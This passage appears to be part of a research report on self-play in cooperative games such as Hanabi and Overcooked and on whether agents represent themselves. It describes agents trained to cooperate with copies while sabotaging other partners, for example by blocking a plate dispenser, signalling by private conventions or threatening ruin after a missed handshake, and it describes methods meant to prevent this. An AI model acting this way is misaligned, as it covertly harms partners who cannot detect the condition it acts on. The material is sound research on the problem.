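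Since the draw comes after the agent's choice, no sequence of past moves tells the agent which partner it will get. Suppose it plays a card that cannot be playable, and this loses c points with either partner. The expected result is

0.75 × (−c) + 0.25 × c = −0.5c

so training discourages the move. A hint that a copy understands and the existing agent misreads, by contrast, is profitable in both cases. The agent can gain from incompatible conventions but not from open sabotage.

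ADVERSITY agents averaged about 24 points in self-play and between 1.9 and 9.1 with the agents they had trained against. They played cards that could not be playable at most 0.1 times per game, and their partners made about half of the wrong plays. An agent trained against Rank Bot learned to signal playable cards by colour rather than rank. It scored 2.2 with Rank Bot, 19.8 with Color Bot and 20.6 with the off-belief agent. These scores are consistent with a clash of conventions between the agent and Rank Bot.

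This remedy needs hidden information that the program can redraw, and ordinary Overcooked has none. Sarkar and colleagues add that cross-play can lead to positions that could never occur in self-play, and no reinterpretation of the past can make those positions look like self-play.

### Sabotage that needs no recognition

Both remedies try to hide the partner's identity. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) argues that this still allows another kind of sabotage. In one of its examples, two players choose simultaneously and share the payoff in the table.

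| | Partner: C | Partner: D | Partner: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays A and C while another plays B and E. Each team scores 1, and both mixed pairs score 0. If the first team replaces C with D, its self-play score drops to 0.9, and the mixed pair of B and D scores −1. The average cross-play score falls from 0 to −0.5, so the change improves the training objective whenever λ is above 0.2.

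The players see nothing before they choose, so hiding the partner's identity cannot prevent this. For the same reason, playing D doesn't show that an agent can recognise its partner. An agent that has learned to play D does so with everyone, including its own copy.

D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Lauffer and colleagues rule it out by requiring every policy to be *rational*, meaning that it is the best response to at least one possible partner. Their training method, rational policy gradient, gives each agent a practice partner called a manipulator. The agent's only objective is to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its play will change what the agent learns, and steers the agent towards a policy that does well with copies and badly with the other agents. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

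They compared three methods in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-play minimisation alone** | 240 | 1.25 |
| **CoMeDi** | 220 | 2 |
| **Rational policy gradient** | 240 | 240 |

In recordings, agents from the first two methods stand in front of the plate dispenser so their partner cannot finish a dish. They score 220 or more with their copies, which would be impossible if they always did this, so their behaviour must depend on the partner. Mixed-play evidently failed to prevent sabotage here. In another test, players collected coins on a grid, and both lost points whenever either stood in a certain corner. CoMeDi agents learned to lose points there in cross-play, while agents trained with rational policy gradient avoided the corner.

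The cross-play score of 240 may not be due to the rationality requirement alone. Lauffer and colleagues also had the agents practise a little with one another for the normal reward, so that the agents would not face unfamiliar behaviour in the test. They report that more of this practice makes agents more robust.

A low score in Cramped Room can also occur without sabotage. A self-play agent scored 240 with its own copy but only 4.6 with a partner that Lauffer and colleagues trained using their method. The partner walked round the kitchen in the opposite direction, and each waited for the other to move aside. In the same kitchen, agents trained with Loo and colleagues' full method served 10.2 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. These scores alone do not show whether the agents blocked one another on purpose or had incompatible routes.

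*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in the rationality requirement. An agent can be the best response to some partner from the start of the game and still sabotage the game in positions that never arise with that partner. The cook with the misplaced plate fits this description. If a copy would ruin the game after a missed handshake, performing the handshake is the best response to the copy. Copies never miss the handshake, so the threat doesn't lower their score. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their training always produces rational policies.

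Wang and colleagues instead reward agents for remaining competent in every position they meet in training, so that some partner could still do well with them from there. They tested this in a five-turn game in which one action ends play at a loss. Agents trained only on results from the start of the game chose this action with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible positions, while agents trained with the competence reward almost never chose it.

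### What the agents recognise

The sabotaging Hanabi agents succeed with copies and fail with strangers because they treat the two differently, whereas Ben's ordinary self-play agent lost the green 5 because it treated a stranger like a copy. Ben's agent played a card that could have been playable, given what the rules had guaranteed, but no interpretation of a partner's hints can justify playing a card that cannot be playable.

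Cui and colleagues' count of such plays is therefore a useful but imperfect test. They compared the sabotaging agents with ADVERSITY agents and with off-belief agents in self-play, but not with ordinary self-play agents in cross-play, which might also sometimes make senseless plays in positions they have never encountered.

The agents seem to cooperate only when a partner shows the right signs, rather than to look out for one particular opponent. When paired with existing agents they had *not* trained against, they played 1.57 cards per game that could not be playable. They also failed with agents trained the same way, as agents from separate runs against Rank Bot averaged 0.64 points together. The agents in each run had apparently developed their own signs, just as self-play agents develop different hints in different runs.

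Cui and colleagues' own scores contain exceptions to their conclusion that these agents sabotage every game with a partner other than themselves. The agents trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot both averaged about 10 points with Rank Bot, and about 9 with each other. Lost games count as zero and the top score is 25, so an average of 10 means the team kept at least one life in at least 40% of games. Rank Bot is not a copy of either agent, but it evidently behaved enough like one for the agents to cooperate with it some of the time.

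The agent responds to a pattern of behaviour that usually comes from a copy but doesn't have to. In the Overcooked example, a simple program written to pick up the misplaced plate would pass as a copy. A real copy would fail if someone replaced its first few moves with random ones.

The reward also does not require the agent to treat this pattern as its own. LIPO's objective applies to any team A₁ and A₂, including two different networks. If A₁ trained with a different network, the same objective would teach it to test for that network's response. In either case, the cook needs only a rule such as "if the plate has moved, make soup; if not, block the partner". The rule earns the same reward whether or not the partner who moves the plate is a copy, and the agent can follow it without any information about which policy it is running itself.

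## Does a convention learned in self-play amount to a representation of oneself?

Ordinary self-play agents never check for a handshake. They nevertheless give a better reason to suspect self-representation, because Ben's agent responds to hints in a way that suits only players who hint as it does. The suspicion rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners because they rely on conventions.
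2. Those conventions are particular to the policy that one training run produced.
3. In self-play, the partner's policy is the agent's own.
4. The agent therefore relies on information about its own policy.
5. An agent that relies on information about its own policy implicitly represents itself.

The argument is that information about a Hanabi network's own policy helps to produce its moves, and that this is enough for a modest kind of self-representation. Nobody supposes that the network contains anything like the sentence "this is how I play".

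### How far the experiments support the argument

Private conventions explain much of the sharp drop in SAD agents' Hanabi scores in cross-play, but unfamiliar positions and sabotage also produce low cross-play scores. Attributing a low score to a convention therefore requires evidence about how partners interpret a particular signal. For example, level-5 off-belief agents misread colour hints from a level-1 partner.

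Some conventions are also shared across runs, as with Rainbow agents and, it seems, agents trained with a high entropy coefficient. An argument that starts from cross-play failures does not cover these conventions.

It matters that another convention would have worked. If every competent player had to hint in the same way, an agent that relied on this would only have information about the game. Since other conventions work, the agent must have information about a policy. But an experimenter can establish this by building an agent that uses a different convention, as Cui and colleagues did with Color Bot, without waiting for two training runs to produce different conventions.

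When one network controls every seat, as in the Hanabi experiments of Hu and colleagues, the partner's policy is the agent's own by construction. But their learning algorithm trains on stored games, so the partner whose habits the network learns is often a slightly older version of itself. Giving hints is also a different part of a policy from reading them. To interpret Anna's hint, Ben's agent needs information about how it would hint from her seat, but not about how it reads hints.

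Off-belief learning breaks the link altogether, since a level-4 agent reads past moves by the level-3 policy.

The inference to "information about its own policy" seems to rely on substituting one description for another, which can mislead. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the case of Patrick, who believes that the dean is wise. The dean lives next door to Frank, whom Patrick has never met. In some conversations we can truly report that Patrick believes Frank's neighbour is wise. The report identifies the right man, but it does not describe how Patrick thinks of him.

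Training fits Ben's agent to its partner's policy, which is also its own. The agent has information about its own policy in the same sense that Patrick has a belief about Frank's neighbour. Self-representation seems to also require that the information be in a form the agent connects with itself. If so, the argument for self-representation uses "about" in two different senses.

### Four claims about the same network

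Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together four claims of very different strength:

- The network's weights fix a policy.
- The agent acts well only if its partners follow that policy, or one close to it.
- The network predicts the moves which that policy would make.
- The network represents the policy as its own.

Every network's weights fix a policy, even if that policy is to play at random. Evidence that an agent relies on conventions supports the claim that it needs partners who play as it does. Neither claim implies that anything in the network predicts a move.

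The earlier example of the playable card shows why. A card is playable with probability 0.3. The partner hints at playable cards with probability h and at other cards with probability g. Suppose that a successful play earns 1 point, a failed play loses 1, and holding the card earns nothing. Playing after a hint is then worthwhile if

0.3h > 0.7g

that is, if h is more than 7/3 of g. The rule "play after a hint, otherwise hold" suits a partner with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. It suits partners with rates of 0.5 and 0.2, or of 0.2 and 0.05, equally well. An agent that follows the rule depends on its partner's policy, but all the rule reflects of that policy is one inequality.

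A network that estimates the value of each move contains more information about the partner. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, 34 hints lead to 27 successes and 7 failures, so playing after a hint is worth (27 − 7)/34 ≈ 0.59. With rates of 0.5 and 0.2, it is worth only about 0.03. The network also estimates the value of playing without a hint. From the two values together, one could solve for both h and g, which in this small example describe the partner's entire hinting habit.

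But an engineer, not the network, would be recovering h and g from the values. The network uses the values to choose its moves and doesn't need h or g. Nothing in training requires any part of it to compute how likely the partner is to hint.

The literature often describes these agents in stronger terms. Hu and colleagues write that self-play can produce layered conventions "which each agent expects the other to understand perfectly". The training objective counts only games in which all players share the policy, but this does not imply that the network contains such an expectation.

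### The shopper who follows his own trail

The difference between having information about a policy and representing it as one's own has a close parallel in the philosophy of self-reference. Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the counter. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the sack in his cart.

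From the start, Perry had a true belief about the shopper with the torn sack, who was Perry himself. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would have expressed as "I am making a mess". No description can replace "I" here. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

In a variation on the story, there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle. Perry sees a man with a leaking sack, points at the reflection, and says, correctly, "He is making a mess." Perry's belief is about himself, but he doesn't realize this, so he speeds up to catch the man instead of stopping.

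Self-play puts a network in much the same position. Its partner's moves come from its own policy, and training fits its responses to those moves. It gets information about its own hinting only as information about its partner. It doesn't need to recognise the partner as a copy of itself to respond well, since the best response to a hint is the same whether the hint comes from a copy or from a different player with the same habits.

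Perry distinguishes what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that leads a person to say "I am making a mess", but only Perry can believe that *Perry* is making a mess by being in that state. The state explains the behaviour, since well-meaning shoppers who are in it will check their own carts. For a network, the corresponding question is whether it has any state that leads it to treat a fact about a policy as a fact about what it will do itself.

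Perry's example of lost hikers shows why this may be hard to detect. Several hikers who take a true-or-false exam drawn from their guidebook can all give the same answers about which mountain is higher and which trail leads where, yet disagree about where they are standing. Their disagreement appears only if the exam includes a sentence such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me." Similarly, a researcher who finds accurate information about a policy inside a network has not shown that the network represents the policy as its own.

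In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and more facts about the world would not help, because he already knows them all.

Lewis concluded that the gods fail to ascribe to themselves properties such as living on the tallest mountain, and that this differs from failing to believe a true proposition. He called such self-ascription belief *de se*, "about oneself". By analogy, a network could contain a complete description of every policy in a tournament but nothing that specifies which one it is running.

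Lewis's full theory also seems to offer a short argument that Ben's agent represents itself. He held that all belief is self-ascription. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. If the agent has any beliefs, on this theory it has beliefs de se, and "my first card is playable" is an obvious example.

This route makes conventions irrelevant, because a level-1 off-belief agent, which reads hints almost literally, would also have beliefs about its own cards. Those beliefs come from its position as a player, not from any information about its policy. The theory also establishes less about self-representation than it seems to. *Primitive Self-Ascription* emphasises that Lewis took self-ascription to be a basic relation that cannot be broken down further. He did not mean that a thinker ascribes a property to an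 object that happens to be itself, as it might ascribe one to somebody else. A thinker could therefore have de se beliefs with no component that stands for itself.

Cappelen and Dever's book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) aimed to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes this aim and calls Perry's answer to the book devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

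The dispute over the word "I" makes little difference to self-play. Even if the shopper's ignorance is nothing special, and he is like someone who doesn't realise that two names belong to the same person, he still has information about himself that he has not connected with himself. A network is in the same position if it tracks "the partner's policy" and is never under pressure to link it with "the policy I run".

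### Information that concerns an agent without representing it

Perry's later paper *Thought without Representation* (1986) contains an example that fits self-play even better. In it, people never leave their small country, have no name for it and never discuss the weather elsewhere. When one of them says "It is raining", the remark is true only if it is raining in that country, but nothing in the speaker's words or thoughts stands for the country. In Perry's terms, the thought *concerns* the place but does not represent it.

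He applied the same idea to the self. A person who sees a ball coming and ducks needs information about the ball, but doesn't also need the thought that the one who sees it is the one who must duck, because the eyes and the legs belong to the same body.

Whether Ben's agent reads a hint correctly depends on its policy being the same as its partner's. Self-play training guarantees that the two policies match, so the network doesn't need to track this internally. The agent's responses concern its own policy in Perry's sense.

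On this view, an agent needs a way to represent whose policy is at work only once its partners vary, as they do in cross-play. Similarly, people who have only ever needed to think "it is raining" need a way to represent places once they hear weather reports from abroad. Without one, they will hear that it is raining in another country and close their windows at home. Ordinary self-play gives an agent the least reason to develop a representation of whose policy is at work, because the agent and its partner never differ.

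An agent that represented a convention as its own could treat "how I hint" and "how my partner hints" as separate matters, and could take a stranger's first odd hint as a sign that the two differ. Ben's agent plays the green 5 without drawing this distinction. The failure does not prove that the agent lacks the distinction, since training never rewarded it for using one, but it is what one would expect if the distinction were missing.

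Agents can also represent beliefs explicitly without using any information about a policy. Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, gave Rainbow agents two sets of probabilities as input, one for the agent's own hand and one for the agent's estimate of what its partner believes about the partner's hand. Since the partner can see cards that the agent cannot, the program fills in the agent's most likely hand and counts the cards that would remain from the partner's point of view. The scheme extends to any depth, beginning with "I believe you believe I believe".

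These probabilities come from counting cards and applying the literal content of hints, so they would be the same whatever policy either player followed. The agents therefore have something close to an explicit model of what they and their partner believe, but it does not include their own conventions.

The nested beliefs alone did not raise scores above those of an ordinary Rainbow agent. Scores improved, by two points in five-player games, when Fuchs and colleagues also rewarded agents for hints that brought the partner's estimated belief closer to the truth. A trained network could add conventions on top of the probabilities. But an agent can evidently model minds explicitly without relying on its own policy, and vice versa.

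### What a self-play agent can be wrong about

So far, "represent" has had a loose meaning in this report. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. On this view, tree rings don't represent a tree's age, even though they carry information about it, because an extra ring isn't an error.

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up into the surface water and dies.

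One can say that the magnet misrepresents where the safe water lies, or that it correctly indicates the direction of the magnetic field but that this direction no longer leads to safety. Dretske regarded the choice between these descriptions as a serious problem for any theory of representation.

Much like the transplanted bacterium, a self-play agent paired with a stranger responds as it always has, and the response that once worked now fails. This gives defenders of self-representation a good argument. Training kept the agent's way of reading hints because it matched the agent's own way of giving them. If the purpose a mechanism acquired in its history determines what it represents, then the agent's reading of hints represents its own policy. This account requires that a representation can be wrong, and cross-play failures seem to meet that requirement.

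The weakness is that cross-play reveals errors about other players and never an error about the agent itself. Suppose we pair the agent from the playable-card example with the partner that has the reverse habit. The agent treats a hinted card as a good bet when the card is very probably unplayable. It is wrong about the card and, if it represents policies at all, about its partner's policy. But it is not wrong about its own policy, because in the other seat it would still hint at playable cards with probability 0.9, as its way of reading hints assumes.

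For the agent to be wrong about itself, how it gives hints would have to change while how it interprets them stayed the same. Something like this may happen briefly during training, when an update changes how the network gives hints and it misinterprets its own copy until later updates adjust how it reads them. Errors about its own policy are therefore possible in principle, but they appear as dips in the self-play score, not in cross-play.

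The appeal to history also leaves unclear whether training selected for a match with the agent's own policy or with its partner's policy. In self-play the two descriptions cover exactly the same games, just as "towards magnetic north" and "towards safe water" cover the same movements in the northern hemisphere. To separate them, we have to look at training in which the players differ.

### Two networks that encode each other

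Suppose networks X and Y train together and neither is a copy of the other. Each comes to depend on the other's policy and fails with partners it did not train with, as in the sender–receiver pairs described earlier.

In the cat-and-dog game, Alice's policy maps pets to lights and Bob's maps lights to guesses, so the two policies are never alike in any interesting sense.

If depending on a policy amounts to representing it, then X represents Y, and self-play differs only in that the partner has the same weights. Suppose Y were replaced by a copy of X that plays exactly as Y did. X would receive the same hints and rewards, and would end up with the same weights. Whether X counts as representing itself would then depend entirely on whether its partner is Y or the copy, which is a fact outside X.

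A defender of the self-representation view can accept this, because what a picture shows depends partly on what was in front of the camera. A camera pointed at a mirror takes a picture of itself, even though the film would look the same if an identical camera had stood behind a pane of glass. By the same reasoning, a network represents whichever network its hints came from, which is itself in self-play and its partner when two networks are paired.

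This position is consistent and is probably the best defence of the step from information to self-representation. But it requires very little for something to count as representing itself. The camera would count because it has a picture of itself, even though the picture changes nothing about what the camera does. On this reading, saying that the agent represents itself just identifies its training partner, which anyone with access to the training code already knew.

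It is also unclear what counts as one agent. When a single network plays both Alice and Bob, it follows a quite different rule in each seat. Bob depends on his own policy if we count each set of weights as one agent, but on somebody else's if we count each seat as one. The same question applies to Bard and colleagues' networks with seat labels. The behaviour is the same either way, so a conclusion that depends on how we count agents can't be about behaviour.

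### An agent that does use its own policy to understand another

An agent can rely on its own policy in a much stronger sense. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for games in which neither player can see the other's goal. With their method, Self Other-Modeling, the agent infers the other player's goal by finding which goal would have led the agent itself to act as the other player did.

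The agent's network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal. It returns a probability for each action. The agent uses this network in two ways:

1. To act, it enters its own position and goal in the places reserved for "self" and its guess about the other player in the place reserved for "other".
2. To interpret the other player's last move, it swaps these inputs. The guessed goal now goes in the place for "self", and the network returns the moves that the agent would make if it stood where the other player stands and had that goal.
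3. It then adjusts the guess, while leaving the weights alone, so that the move it saw becomes more probable. In the reported experiments, it made ten such adjustments after each move.

Suppose the other player steps towards a cyan coin. If the network gives this step a probability of 0.6 when the guessed goal is "cyan", 0.2 when it is "orange" and 0.1 when it is "red", the adjustments push the guess towards cyan.

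Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in a game with twelve coins on a grid, four in each of three colours. Each player secretly receives a colour. At the end, the team's score is the square of the number of coins it collected in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other player's colour, minus the square of the number in the colour that belongs to neither. Taking all twelve coins would earn 16 + 16 − 16 = 16 points, while taking only the eight in the players' colours would earn 32. Each player therefore benefits from finding out the partner's colour early.

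Self Other-Modeling clearly outscored three alternatives. One had no model of the other player, one had an extra output that predicted the other player's next action, and one used a second network for that prediction. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of modeling the other player with one's own policy, because Self Other-Modeling was also the only method that explicitly estimated the other player's goal.

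The two players have separate weights, so each agent uses its own policy to model another player whose policy may differ. In Hanabi self-play, an agent and its partner share the same policy, but nothing shows that the agent interprets a hint by simulating that policy. It may only have learned which responses lead to higher reward.

Self Other-Modeling therefore meets the third of the four claims by design, because the agent predicts the moves that its own policy would make. It is less clear whether the agent represents the policy *as its own*. The programmers had it use the same weights to act and to predict. Its inputs do distinguish "self" from "other", but these labels apply to positions and goals, and no part of the agent stands for the policy.

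The agent can be wrong about the other player, whose policy may differ from its own, but it cannot be wrong about its own policy, because it consults the policy itself rather than a record of it. If representation strictly requires the possibility of error, then this agent, the clearest case of one that uses its own policy to understand others, represents them but not itself.

### Tests that could separate the claims

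Cross-play cannot distinguish these possibilities, but other experiments might. None of the studies discussed so far included the experiments proposed below.

Researchers could record an agent's network activity while it plays Hanabi with a copy of itself, then train a simple classifier to predict the partner's next move from that activity. This classifier should beat another of the same simple form that is given only the agent's observations. Otherwise, its success would show only that the game makes the move easy to guess.

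Researchers could then have the agent play with strangers and look at positions where the stranger's move differs from the one a copy of the agent would make. If the classifier still predicts the copy's move, the network contains a forecast that fits its own policy. This would support the claim that the network predicts that policy's moves, provided the forecast also affects what the agent does. A shared network also chooses moves when it plays as the partner, so the classifier could pick up features unrelated to prediction. To check, the researchers could alter the decoded activity and see whether the agent's own move changes to suit the altered forecast.

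A positive result would not show that the network represents the policy as its own, because the same experiment on two different networks could also find that one encodes a prediction of the other's moves.

Researchers could retrain a finished agent, A, to change only how it gives hints, so that it uses colour hints to protect cards instead of to point out playable ones. They would retrain it only on turns when it gives a hint, and never show it a position in which it has just received one. They could then test how the altered agent, A′, interprets colour hints.

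| | A′ reads hints from A′ | A′ reads hints from A |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading follows the change** | Correctly | Incorrectly |
| **Reading stays as it was** | Incorrectly | Correctly |

If the agent's way of giving hints changes but its responses to hints stay the same, the network stored the two separately. The responses would then no longer match the agent's own policy, which is the kind of error that cross-play never produces. But nothing would connect them with the agent, since they would not change when its behaviour did.

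If the agent's reading of hints changes with its hinting, the two abilities share some mechanism, as they do in Self Other-Modeling. That would be the best evidence so far that the agent uses its own policy to interpret others. The experiment would still need a control, because retraining one ability can affect any other that shares its weights. Swapping red hints with blue ones would be a poor choice of change, because the network could learn the swap by confusing the two colours in its first layers. Its reading would then change with its hinting even if it didn't use its own policy to interpret others. The researchers could also make the same change to one member of a pair of different networks. That member's reading should stay the same, because its partner still hints as before.

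One test is to tell the agent something about a policy without saying that the policy is its own. Only this kind of test would correspond to the moment when Perry looks into his own cart. Before a game, the agent could receive recordings of several players and a warning that one of them will have its red and blue hints swapped in transmission. Sometimes the recordings of the affected player would come from the agent's own policy. An agent that connected the recorded play with itself could correct its hints from the first one, while an agent that only had accurate information about each policy would have to wait until its partner reacted strangely.

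Ordinary Hanabi networks have no input for such a warning. Researchers would have to train them to use one, and the ability might then come from that training rather than from self-play. Agents based on language models could take the test without modification, since both the recordings and the warning can be text.

### Building AI without a model of itself

The distinction between carrying information about oneself and representing it as about oneself also matters for proposals to keep self-knowledge out of AI systems. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system that has no concept of "me" but can still carry information about itself. In the post's example, an oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico reads about itself in the newspapers and tries to predict what such a machine would do. It reasons about the machine as it would about anything else and never concludes that the machine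 is "me", just as Perry sees the shopper in the mirror without realizing that he is the shopper.

By the post's standard, a traditional reinforcement-learning agent is self-aware because its models contain a special concept of its own actions. A Hanabi agent might qualify because its record of the game can separate its own moves from its partner's. That distinction doesn't depend on conventions, so a level-1 off-belief agent would qualify just as easily.

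Self-play points to a gap in the proposal. The network gives and reads hints by a convention it shares with its copies, and it needs no special mark for "me" to do this. An inspection could therefore find no self-awareness, as the post defines it, in a system that still behaves in ways only its copies can interpret. One commenter on the post made the related objection that evolution has no concept of itself, yet produces self-preservation and ever greater efficiency.

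Another commenter suggested that excluding feedback loops that carry information about the system would be enough, but thought this would be very hard in practice. Self-play training is such a loop, because the network's own moves come back to it as its partner's. The post's author preferred to keep self-knowledge out of the world-model and leave the loops in place. That would not remove the kind of dependence found in Hanabi, which comes from the loop and doesn't require self-knowledge in the world-model.

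In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant discuss a parallel difficulty with models of humans. They argue for more research on AI systems that do not model humans, partly because such systems would be less able to manipulate people, and partly because human judgement would be a more independent check on their output. They concede that information about people can enter a system unnoticed, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

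They do not discuss systems that model themselves, but the same difficulty arises there. A system designed without a self-model can still learn information about its own behaviour. Off-belief learning comes closest to preventing this, but it does so by changing the training process, and only for how the agent interprets past moves.
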